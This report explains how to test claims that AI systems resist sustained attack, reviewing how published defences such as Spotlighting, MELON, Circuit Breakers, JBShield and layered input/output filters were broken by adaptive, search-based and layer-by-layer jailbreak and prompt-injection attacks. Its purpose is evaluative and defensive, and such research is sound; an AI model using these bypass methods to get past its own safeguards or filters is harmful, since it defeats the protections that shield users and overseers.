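# Testing trust-based AI safety claims under sustained attack: how to design the campaign and report the result

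## What a trust-based safety claim is and what an attack can show about it

A trust-based safety claim is a claim that an AI system is safe because it behaves well under pressure, rather than because it is incapable of harm or physically contained. A company makes such a claim when it releases a chatbot that has learned a good deal of dangerous chemistry and assures the public that the chatbot will not reveal it, even to people who work hard to get it. Testers check the claim by playing the part of those people, which is called red teaming. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) reports that every major AI laboratory now publishes safety evaluations before deploying a new model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as the main empirical basis for their decisions.

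The phrase "trust-based safety claim" has no settled definition, and writers use "trust" in several senses. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) starts from a common definition, in which A trusts B when A expects B to look after A's interests and is willing to be vulnerable to what B does. The vulnerability applies to safety claims too, since nobody needs to trust a system that could not hurt them. The belief about A's interests is stronger than a safety claim needs. A chatbot can refuse to help a poisoner without caring about anyone, so the sense used here assumes nothing about motives. It also does not assume, as some proposals do, that mutual trust between people and AI systems would itself make the systems safe.

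### Where the claim sits among safety arguments

The established category nearest to a trust-based safety claim comes from the literature on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal practice to the British nuclear industry of 1965. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted it to advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four kinds. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have since built on that scheme.

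Suppose the worry is that a model might help someone make a biological weapon. In an inability argument, developers claim that the model could not do this in any realistic setting, perhaps because it still fails after testers train it specifically on related tasks. In a control argument, they accept that the model could help if left alone, but claim that measures around it, such as monitoring, make the outcome impossible in practice. In a trustworthiness argument, they accept that the model has both the ability and the opportunity to cause the harm, but claim that it will not because it robustly behaves as they intend. Clymer and colleagues give resistance to jailbreaks, truthfulness and obedience to the developer's rules as examples of what developers might claim in such an argument. In a deference argument, developers rely on the judgement of AI advisers, claiming that these advisers are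 at least as credible as human decision-makers and vouch for the system.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the four arguments in that order as systems grow more capable. In an early statement of its plans, the UK institute (AISI) judged that the models of the time lacked the capabilities for certain severe risks, such as irreversible loss of human control, so arguments from capability tests were enough. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) explains why arguments from inability and control should stop working as systems improve. An inability argument fails once the system has the capability. A control argument depends on a red team whose best strategies are at least as good as the system's own, which becomes hard to defend when the system rivals human experts. Developers are then left to argue that the system is trustworthy.

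A trust-based claim is mostly a trustworthiness argument, but it can also cover safeguards outside the model. Clymer and colleagues count the monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs as control, yet the claim "this product will not help anyone build a weapon" commonly rests on both the model's own refusals and a filter. An attacker has to get past both, so it makes sense to test them together. Here, a claim about the combination counts as trust-based as long as it concerns how the whole system responds to attackers.

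Some writers would prefer not to rely on trust-based safety claims at all. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that security built on trust is fragile and that developers should build on distrust, using permissions that hold whatever the model's internal state. *Against Coercion* (2026), by contrast, objects that controlling a system able to reason about its own situation amounts to coercion. The case for permissions is strong for software agents, where an operator can withhold the right to delete files. Permissions help less when the answer itself is dangerous, because a chatbot that is allowed to answer questions already has the permission it needs to cause harm.

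Trust-based claims come in two kinds, which need different tests. A safeguard claim concerns what people can get out of the system. For example, the claim "it will not help build a weapon" holds if someone who asks a chatbot for help making a nerve agent, is refused, and rephrases the request still gets nothing useful. A conduct claim concerns how the model acts. Suppose an AI assistant that keeps a firm's accounts makes a costly mistake, and the manager asks what happened. The claim "it will not deceive its operator" holds if the assistant reports the mistake, even when a cover story would make it look better. The chatbot case has a human adversary, and a reader can usually judge the result from the transcript alone. The accounts case may have no outside adversary, and whoever judges the answer has to know what the model knew.

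### The basic terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops a system from giving harmful help, such as refusal training or a filter on inputs and outputs. Developers increasingly stack several across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. A jailbreak is an input that gets a user past the safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. "Most" has no standard meaning, so each study has to state its threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters against universal jailbreaks, reserved its most serious category for an attack that answered more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the score of a model without safeguards.

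In a prompt injection, someone other than the user plants instructions in material that the system reads, such as a web page or an email. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak by whose wishes the attack defeats. In a jailbreak the user defeats the wishes of the model's designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider defeats those of the user, who could lose private data or have messages sent in their name.

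A threat model states who the attackers are, what they want, what access they have, and how much time and money they can use. Without one, a safety claim has no definite meaning, because the same chatbot may resist a student who attacks it for an afternoon and fail against a funded team that works for months.

A static attack is one that the tester fixes in advance, while an adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on how the target or its defence works and responds. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) describes the usual way to run static attacks at scale, which uses a library of techniques, a corpus of harmful prompts, and a judge that decides which responses count as successes. This judge, which can be a person or a model, is called the grader. Separately, tests differ in how long they last. A one-shot test tries each harmful request once, while in a sustained campaign the attackers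 repeat, extend and revise their attempts up to a stated budget.

Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know whether it is a percentage of attempts or of requests. Suppose testers make ten attempts on each of 100 harmful requests, and 50 of the requests succeed exactly once. The success rate is 5% of attempts but 50% of requests. The difference can also be large in practice. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* puts the success rate of prompt injection at about 50% when attackers get ten attempts, which would be about 7% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

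### Sampling typical use and searching for the worst case

Ordinary product testing works by sampling. A tester collects inputs that resemble what users will send and takes the failure rate on them as an estimate of the failure rate in use. This is sound as long as the inputs in use come from roughly the same distribution as the test inputs.

An adversary breaks that condition on purpose. Imagine a chatbot that gives dangerous help on one in a million ordinary prompts. A sample of 10,000 such prompts has about a 99% chance of containing no failure, and in ordinary use the flaw might hardly matter. But an attacker looks for weak refusals, tries variations on the prompts that produced them, and can reuse any failure he finds every day. Kaur states the general point formally. A clean result on the test distribution puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment without an assumption linking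 the two, because all the harm may lie in a region of inputs that is very rare in the test but common in deployment.

Adversarial tests narrow this gap without closing it. One failure that Clymer and colleagues list is the "pushover", a system that withstands evaluators' small jailbreaking effort but gives way to the much larger collective effort of users. Nasr and colleagues conclude that worst-case robustness means robustness against the strongest possible attacker, who knows the defence's design and has no artificial limit on computing. This standard is reasonable for academic defences, and they say they aim to learn whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Developers often want to make the weaker claim that breaking the system would take more resources than a given attacker has, which has to be tested with a stated budget.

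The choice between a one-shot test and a sustained campaign also matters more now that models have improved. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) reports that naive single-prompt jailbreaks increasingly fail, while adversaries who iterate against a model's refusals remain a credible threat. A test that uses only single-prompt jailbreaks will therefore tend to show attack success rates near zero, even for systems that differ a good deal in how well they resist persistent attacks.

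### Why one success refutes and many failures only support

"The system will never help a user build a weapon" is a universal claim, so one genuine success by an attacker refutes it, but no number of failed attacks can prove it. A success is genuine if the grader was right, the help was real, and the attacker stayed within the threat model. *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (Herley, 2016) explains that the same asymmetry holds for computer security in general. People can observe that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because security depends on what happens in the future. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not show that the password is secure, because perhaps nobody tried to guess it. More years without incident also could not refute the claim that a thief will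 eventually guess it, unless the claim includes a date.

Formal proof only partly solves the problem, because every proof begins from assumptions about the attacker. Herley points out that if a designer wrongly assumes attackers cannot do something, the first successful attack exposes the mistake, but nothing ever exposes the mistake of assuming they can. Attack testing can therefore reveal that a safeguard is too weak, but never that it was unnecessary. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) accepts this limit and proposes that security claims develop as Popper thought scientific theories do, and as Lakatos thought mathematical theorems do, with each counterexample forcing a revision.

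Failed attacks still count for something, and how much they count for is calculable. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the system is unsafe and that it is acceptably safe. Let q₁ be the chance that a given campaign succeeds if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the system is safe. When the campaign fails, the odds that the system is unsafe shrink by the factor

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

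For a claim of "never", a safe system is one that no attack within the threat model can break, so q₀ is zero and the factor is 1 − q₁. If a team would break nine out of ten breakable systems, its failure reduces the odds that the claim is false to a tenth of their original value, whereas failure by a team that would break only one in ten leaves nine-tenths of those odds and is almost no evidence for the claim. A report of failed attacks therefore needs to include evidence of the attackers' strength, so that readers can estimate q₁. Past results suggest that q₁ has often been low. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero.

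Repeating probes adds less evidence than it appears to. If an expert sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the response to the last, the probes are not independent and count as one trial on Kaur's accounting. A second trial requires a different operator who starts from scratch and shares no knowledge with the first.

The asymmetry is greatest when the claim is "never" and smaller when the claim is about a rate. Kaur considers a fixed test of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, and asks how much the result should change the view of someone deciding between a given rate of harm and half that rate. The factors below are Kaur's figures converted into changes in the odds of the higher rate.

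| Rates under comparison | No harmful output in 520 | One harmful output in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% against 0.5% | odds divided by about 14 | odds divided by about 7 |
| 0.1% against 0.05% | odds multiplied by 0.77 | odds multiplied by 1.54 |
| 0.001% against 0.0005% | odds multiplied by 0.997 | odds multiplied by 1.99 |

Where harm is fairly common, a clean result is strong evidence, stronger than a single failure. This comparison slightly overstates the strength of the clean result, because a system that failed 1% of the time should have failed about five times, so in the top row even a single failure favors the lower rate. Where harm is rare, a clean result is almost no evidence, and one failure nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate. If the prompts are independent, 520 clean prompts establish with 95% confidence that the system fails on no more than 0.57% of prompts like those in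 the test, or about one in 174. That limit may be low enough for rude language, but it is far too high for help with a weapon, where one complete answer in the wrong hands could be the whole of the harm.

Clymer and colleagues therefore treat passing a red team as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthiness argument. Drawing on safety engineering, Feakins and colleagues go further and argue that much of the work on AI safety cases presents a system as safe because its developer could find nothing wrong with it at deployment, which no other safety-critical industry would accept. Engineers test aircraft engines against bird strikes, but the case that an engine is safe rests mainly on the decisions they made while designing it.

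## Claims that failed under later attacks

Researchers have repeatedly reported that a machine-learning system resists attack, and others have then broken it with a better attack. The longest record of this comes from image classifiers, programs that label pictures as, for example, "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier label it wrongly. Attackers usually find one by making many small changes to the picture, guided by gradients, which show how each change would affect the classifier's error. Defenders in this field report the classifier's accuracy under attack, so a higher figure is better for the defender.

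### Image classifiers

*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a cycle, now more than a decade old, in which researchers propose defences and adaptive attackers break them. Early in this cycle, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods and showed that attackers could evade all of them.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference. Each was said to withstand an attacker with full access to the classifier. Seven of the nine owed their good results to obfuscated gradients. Their designs made the gradients missing, random or useless, so the usual attack failed to find pictures that fooled the classifier, although such pictures still existed close by. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly, while staying within the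 threat model that each paper had set.

One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each image before classifying it. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack, optimised against a small fixed set of random patterns. They did not test an attack on a wider range of patterns, which they called "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran one by averaging the gradient over the whole range, and accuracy fell to 0.0%.

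In a second case, the original paper already contained evidence that its test was weak. The defence recoded the colours of each picture and trained the classifier on adversarial examples, and the paper claimed 80% accuracy under its own gradient attack. A better approximation of the gradient cut accuracy to 30%, below the roughly 50% that the same kind of training achieved without the recoding. The paper had also reported that adversarial examples made on a different model cut accuracy further than its own gradient attack did, to 67%. An attacker with full access can do anything that an attacker without it can do, so full access should never produce the weaker result. Here it did, so the full-access attack had probably malfunctioned.

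Two of the nine defences survived, and both relied on training against adversarial examples. The paper introducing the better-known one had already included every check for obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues recommend. The other paper claimed only 16% accuracy, because its own tests included a strong attack.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences that researchers tested with adaptive attacks before publishing them rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences, almost all of them already tested this way, and broke all thirteen. The original researchers acknowledged that the attacks worked in twelve cases and did not reply in the other.

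One of the thirteen defences was reported to have 50.0% accuracy under attack. It deliberately made the classifier's response jagged, so that gradients gave an attacker no useful direction. The original tests used gradient attacks of 20 to 40 steps, without repeats, and adversarial examples borrowed from another model. Tramèr and colleagues first ran a standard attack for 400 steps, which found adversarial examples only by luck. They then smoothed out the jaggedness by averaging over 20,000 randomly varied copies of the picture at each step, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The original tests had lacked an attack suited to misleading gradients, and running a standard attack for longer did little to make up for that.

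Another of the thirteen defences varied its answers at random, as chatbots do, so its flaw matters for them too. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered picture several times, the classifier mislabelled it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could therefore succeed just by resending one picture, and a test that tried each picture once would have missed most of these failures.

The problem remains open for image classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* concludes that training against attacks still produces classifiers that withstand attacks in tests, but that it scales poorly, does not carry over between threat models, and lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

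### Twelve defences for language models

Researchers repeated the early mistakes with language models. Nasr and colleagues argue that language model defences were tested less well in 2025 than image defences were a decade before, because most researchers either reused a fixed list of old attack prompts or ran a generic attack program on a small budget. The twelve defences they broke fall into four groups: instructions added to the prompt, extra training, separate filters, and checks that depend on a secret.

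For each defence, they picked the attack they thought most likely to work. In the search attack, a language model proposes variations on the most promising earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model is trained on its successes and failures against the target. They also used a gradient attack and a contest among human attackers. They kept the benchmark from each defence's original paper wherever they could. Those benchmarks differ, so they warn that the figures may not be comparable across defences.

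**Added instructions.** Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both are meant to keep a model on its task when a document contains a prompt injection. Their favourable figures came from AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an AI assistant handles messages, travel and files. AgentDojo's designers fixed the injections in advance, and the success rate of these attacks was as low as 1%. The search attack raised it above 95% for both defences. RPO, the third defence in this group, adds an instruction that a program has optimised to block known jailbreaks. It failed on 98% of harmful requests under the reinforcement-learning attack and 96% under the gradient attack. The earlier tests of all three defences left out attacks designed with the added instruction in mind.

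The 1% figure overstates how much Spotlighting helps, even against fixed attacks. It comes from a model that had already been trained to resist prompt injection, and only 5% of the fixed attacks succeeded against that model without Spotlighting. On Google's Gemini-2.5 Pro, the fixed attacks succeeded in 28% of scenarios with Spotlighting and 30% without it. The table gives Nasr and colleagues' figures for the defences they tested on AgentDojo, with two of the four underlying models. Success rates are shares of scenarios, and the last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completed.

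| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini-2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini-2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
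| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

On OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, attacks succeeded 47% of the time with Spotlighting and 75% with no defence, although Nasr and colleagues write that the added instructions made models no more robust. They expect that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this. It is plausible, since each scenario got only one run of the search and results varied a good deal between runs.

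**Extra training.** Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained the model in ways that were meant to help it withstand attacks beyond those used in training. MetaSecAlign reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. The reinforcement-learning attack succeeded every time against both Circuit Breakers and StruQ. StruQ's original test had measured whether an injection could make the model print a chosen phrase. The original tests of all three defenses left out attacks that differ in kind from the training examples. Nasr and colleagues note that the only training that has made image classifiers truly robust generates new attacks against the model throughout training, and that even this protects only against the type of attack used.

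**Filters.** A filter is a second model that inspects text and blocks anything it classifies as an attack. Developers train such filters on known attacks and harmless prompts. The search attack, which received the filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, got past three of the four filters in about 90% or more of scenarios on Gemini-2.5 Pro, and past PIGuard in 71%. PIGuard stopped more attacks than the others, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed from 74% to 39%. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block real notes.

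**Secret checks.** Data Sentinel and MELON rely on information the attacker supposedly lacks. Data Sentinel tests incoming text by asking a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring that text, and flags the text if the model fails. In its original evaluation, it missed almost no attacks, including some heuristic adaptive ones. The reinforcement-learning attack bypassed it every time and made the target model perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless substitute for the user's request and flags an attack if the assistant takes the same actions. On a Llama model, the search attack succeeded in 76% of scenarios when the attacker did not know how MELON worked and in 95% when the attacker did, so secrecy gave MELON only a little protection.

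Human attackers did better than the automated search. Over 500 people entered a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. On each of the 29 scenarios that the contest shared with the search attack, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded on 69% of them. The humans had an advantage in this comparison, because many people tried each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

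The defences look much stronger when success is measured per submission, because most submissions to the contest failed. With MELON protecting a reasoning version of Gemini-2.5 Pro, 0.4% of submissions succeeded, compared with 11.1% with no defence, but the contestants as a group still beat every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tested, but they left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text. They did so because an injection cannot change a plan that already exists, so the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. Those designs make an assistant less useful, since they work only for tasks it can plan in advance. Athalye and colleagues had likewise set aside two defences with mathematical proofs. Both sets of results concern defences that rely on a model to recognise or resist an attack, as most trust-based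 claims do.

### Circuit Breakers and JBShield

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) tested Circuit Breakers much more widely than most defenses are tested. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, they trained models so that the internal activity that precedes a harmful answer leads to a refusal or nonsense. They claimed that this prevents harmful output "even in the presence of powerful unseen attacks". Their tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with no attack and with nine attacks. The average attack success rate fell from 76.7% to 9.8% on a Mistral model and from 38.1% to 3.8% on a Llama model.

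One of the nine was an embedding attack, in which the attacker directly adjusts the numbers that represent words inside the model. In the first test, it succeeded on 15.7% of requests with Mistral and 9.6% with Llama. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, repeated the attack with three changes. A different optimiser and a more sensible starting text raised the figures to 57.2% and 51.7%. They then collected 20 answers per request during the attack and counted the request as broken if any answer was harmful, which raised both figures to 100%. They did not tune the attack.

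Both teams call the embedding attack unrealistically strong against a company's private model, since outsiders cannot access the model's internals. Schwinn and Geisler use it to check the test itself. An attacker who can change the internal numbers without limit should always succeed, and their attack succeeded on 100% of requests against three ordinary models, so a figure of 9.6% suggested that the attack behind it was broken. Circuit Breakers might still have withstood realistic attackers, who have to use words. The later 100% result by Nasr and colleagues largely rules this out, because their attack did use words. However, their attacking model learned from the probabilities that the target assigned to harmful text, which gave it more access than an ordinary customer has.

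The claim for JBShield was that attacks that append a string of optimised characters to a harmful request succeeded 0% of the time on a Llama model. JBShield computes two scores from the model's internal activity, one for harmful content and one for signs of a jailbreak, and flags the request only if both are high. The JBShield paper included an adaptive attack aimed at the two scores, but *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that the paper did not describe this attack in detail and that the code was not released.

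Derya and Sunar had full access to both the model and the defence, and they needed several tries to find an attack that worked well. Their first attack suppressed the model's tendency to refuse and succeeded at most 6.1% of the time. The second ignored refusal and lowered JBShield's scores instead, succeeding at most 50% of the time. The third targeted both refusal and the harmful-content score. It reached 53.4%, or 30.7% when JBShield also steered the model's internal activity towards safety. After they recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts, the best results were 64.1% without steering and 38.0% with it. The first test had left out an attack that exploits the rule for combining the scores. JBShield requires both scores to be high, so an attacker needs to lower only one.

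Derya and Sunar calculate these percentages only over the requests for which the program produced an attack string, so they are higher than they would be over all 100 requests. The third attack's 53.4% is out of 88 such requests, so it broke about 47 of the 100, which still refutes a claim of 0%. The second attack reached 50% on 94 requests, which is also 47, so the third attack's extra sophistication made no difference by this measure.

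Derya and Sunar then propose a replacement that takes readings at three depths in the model for each of the last five pieces of the input. It flags any prompt whose 15 readings resemble neither those of ordinary harmless prompts nor those of ordinary harmful ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, it caught all 164 of the attack strings that had worked against JBShield's design. Derya and Sunar also attacked the replacement with full knowledge of how it works. Their best attack succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield.

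That is a better test than JBShield had, but the defenders measured the 7% themselves, on one model, with a limit of 600 steps per request. Most attempts reached the limit. The few successes came after 181 steps on average, which is some evidence that a longer run would not help much. The replacement also caught only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an older attack in which a language model rewrites requests in natural prose. This is a bigger worry, because a real attacker would use whichever method works best, and PAIR needs no access to the model's internals. Derya and Sunar list the single model and the poor result on PAIR among their limitations and leave embedding attacks to future work.

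### Layered filters and Constitutional Classifiers

Companies keep their layered safeguards private, so McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues built an open set to attack in *STACK* (2026), a study led by the research organisation FAR.AI. They put one filter on the inputs of a small open model and another on its outputs. They made the attacker's job harder by letting the filters refuse 15% of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could tolerate.

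An older attack, which rewords requests using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 0% of a set of plainly dangerous requests, even with 40 tries at each. A developer might well have claimed from this result that the layers worked. McKenzie and colleagues then attacked the layers one at a time and combined what worked against each. This staged attack succeeded on 71% of the requests. A version they developed on a stand-in system, without practicing on the target, still succeeded on 33%. The older attack involved repeated tries but made no use of the information that could have been gathered about the separate layers.

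The 71% result depends on the attacker being able to see which layer had blocked each request, and so work through the layers in order. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, exposed the same information to developers who used its Opus 4 model. An easy fix would be to stop telling users which layer refused them, although the 33% result shows that this would not be enough.

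Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, the system that inspired this experiment, also filters a model's inputs and outputs. The company claimed that the system would stop universal jailbreaks. Anthropic first tested this privately by offering outside red-teamers a reward, and none of them found a single technique that got answers to all the test questions. In February 2025 it opened a demonstration to the public, and within about a week several participants had passed every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The private exercise had left out the wider range of people and ideas that a public challenge attracts. McKenzie and colleagues similarly warn that a time-limited exercise, though it may be a good proxy for attackers of low to medium sophistication, could severely overestimate security against more sophisticated ones.

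The later version, Constitutional Classifiers++, evaluates an answer together with the conversation that led to it, whereas the first version's output filter evaluated the answer alone. An answer that looks innocent by itself may be plainly harmful when read with the question. After this change, in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

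### What defenders say in reply

Anthropic has replied that a safeguard does not have to stop every universal jailbreak to be worthwhile, because those that remain take far more effort to find. The data of Nasr and colleagues allow a rough check of this argument for other defences. On Gemini-2.5 Pro, the search attack needed a median of 13 queries to succeed with no defence, 30 with the Protect AI filter and 46 with PIGuard. On GPT-5 Mini, the median rose from 58 queries to 110 with MELON. These medians understate the increase because they leave out the scenarios in which the search never succeeded, but a program can easily make even 46 queries, more than triple the undefended median.

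The same increase can matter more to a person typing attacks by hand. Based on the contest's success rates, attackers needed about 9 submissions per success against the reasoning version of Gemini-2.5 Pro without MELON and 250 with it. That could turn an hour of work into several days. But on one setting of GPT-5, attacks succeeded slightly more often with MELON than without it.

Academic attackers mostly reject the argument that a system is robust because attacking it takes a lot of time or computing power. Athalye and colleagues write that a system on which an attack takes ten seconds is no more robust than one on which it takes one second, if the attack succeeds equally often on both. Nasr and colleagues similarly write that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. This is a fair objection to an unqualified claim of robustness, but not to a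 company's claim that it can hold off only attackers with a stated budget. Few of the broken claims specified a budget. The papers reported attack success rates near zero and left readers to infer that a successful attack was close to impossible.

Defenders can also argue that a broken safeguard still deters casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues concede this for filters, which they consider limited but useful for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. The older attack's 0% success rate in FAR.AI's experiment supports the point, since most people who try to misuse a chatbot will not invent a staged attack. But this deterrence weakens once somebody publishes a working technique, especially a universal jailbreak, because anyone can then copy it without the skill needed to find it.

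### Why the first tests missed so much

The simplest mistake was to use attacks that predate the defence. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo succeeded in 0% of scenarios, both with every defence that Nasr and colleagues tried and with no defence at all, while the search attack broke the undefended model in 75%. A useless defence added to GPT-5 Mini would have received a perfect score on the standard test. The undefended model therefore belongs in every such test, because if it also passes, the test cannot show that the defence does anything.

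Many later tests were adaptive in name only. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often took an attack that had broken an earlier defence and ran it on their own defence without much thought about how theirs differed. They suspect that attackers are partly to blame, because papers that break a defence usually present the final attack and omit the failed attempts that led to it. Derya and Sunar did publish their failed attempts. If they had stopped after their first attack, which was adaptive and plausible, they would have reported that JBShield blocked about 94% of attacks.

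Testers also stopped too soon. They had tried only single-step attacks on one of the 2018 image defences, even though its random behaviour made a single gradient reading unreliable. Collecting more answers from Circuit Breakers raised the attack success rate from about half to 100%. Extra attempts are the easiest improvement a tester can make, but they do little when the attack does not suit the target, as FAR.AI found when 40 tries per request failed.

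When an attack failed, authors tended to credit the defence without checking whether the attack worked properly. Athalye and colleagues list signs of a faulty attack: it falls short of 100% success even with no limit on its changes, random guessing finds failures that it missed, or a larger budget brings no more success. A tester can check for these signs without inventing a stronger attack, because an attack that works properly would show none of them. Fewer such checks exist for language models, because nobody has an attack on them as dependable as the gradient attack is on images. Nasr and colleagues recommend other attacks on language models over gradient attacks, which are still unreliable, and advise authors to spend time trying to break their own defences by hand.

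Claims about complicated defences were especially likely to be overconfident. A generic attack often fails against a system with many parts because it has to get past all of them at once, and that failure can be mistaken for evidence that the system is strong. Tramèr and colleagues found that such a system often depended on only one or two of its parts, and that an attack on those alone was simpler and stronger. An attacker broke JBShield by lowering one of its two scores, and attackers got past FAR.AI's filters by defeating them one at a time. A test of the whole system therefore needs to include attacks on each part, even if no ordinary user could reach that part directly.

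## Stating the claim so that an attack could refute it

Few of the broken claims specified a budget, so their developers could still object that an attack had taken too long. Developers and testers can avoid such disputes by agreeing on the exact claim before testing starts.

The assurance "the model refuses dangerous biology requests" is not testable as written, because it doesn't specify which requests are dangerous or how many failures are too many. If the model refused 990 of 1,000 requests, a developer could cite that result to defend the assurance and a critic could reject it because of the other ten, and neither would be clearly wrong. A testable version needs a threat model, a named behaviour, a period during which the claim holds, and a failure threshold, which is the result at which everyone agrees that the claim is false.

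If these terms aren't fixed before the results arrive, either side can interpret them in its own favor. A developer can say that real attackers would have given up a week before the red team succeeded, and a critic can keep adding weeks until an attack succeeds.

Even careful safety arguments leave such terms undefined. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. An inability argument like this needs clear terms as much as a trust-based one does. DeepMind never defined "severe harm" in the argument, and had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms are severe. The reviewers replied that, until society does, the company must state what scale of harm it means. They defined severe harm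 as a single incident that causes over $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers could not tell whether the "internal deployment" covered by the argument meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, or whether "the model" included its tools and filters. They still found the argument unusually explicit for the field. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that new laws increasingly build companies' own safety frameworks into reporting requirements, so loose wording now has legal consequences too.

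### The AI Security Institute's five steps

In February 2025, the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* proposed a five-step process for testing safeguards against misuse. It comes with a template of practical questions for developers to answer.

The first step is to write down what the safeguards are required to do. Developers can derive this requirement from their usage policies by rewriting a rule for users as a requirement for the safeguards. For example, "Users may not use the model for cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from using the model for cyberattacks". A user who then manages to use the model for a cyberattack has shown that the safeguards failed, as well as breaking the policy. AISI recommends adding the threat actors and any assumptions to the requirement.

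The next step is a safeguards plan, which lists what the developer will put in place. System safeguards stop people who can use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep threat actors off the system, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. Testers need this list to know what they are attacking. A plan that listed only the model's refusals would leave out the filters and account checks on which protection may depend.

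The third step is to gather and document evidence. This can include red-teaming of the whole system or its parts, automated attacks, and static tests on existing datasets, although the record of failed defences suggests that static tests deserve little weight. AISI wants third parties either to gather the evidence or to assess what the developer has gathered. Because new jailbreaks keep appearing, the developer then writes a plan for regular reassessment. In the last step, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient and writes a justification. AISI suggests asking outsiders to criticise the justification and publishing it, with sensitive parts removed if necessary.

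A developer could follow all five steps and still not know how strong the safeguards need to be. If a red-teamer needs 40 hours to get a useful answer, for example, the developer still has to decide whether 40 hours is enough. Three months later, the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* identified this as the remaining challenge and gave a worked example of one solution.

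### From attackers' effort to a threshold

That example is a safety case for an imaginary developer. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) supposes that the developer's assistant would give real help with some large-scale harm if it had no safeguards. The developer sets a limit, T, on the harm it will risk, measured for instance in expected deaths or financial damage per year. It then argues that the safeguards keep the risk below T by making attacks take so long that many people will give up before they succeed.

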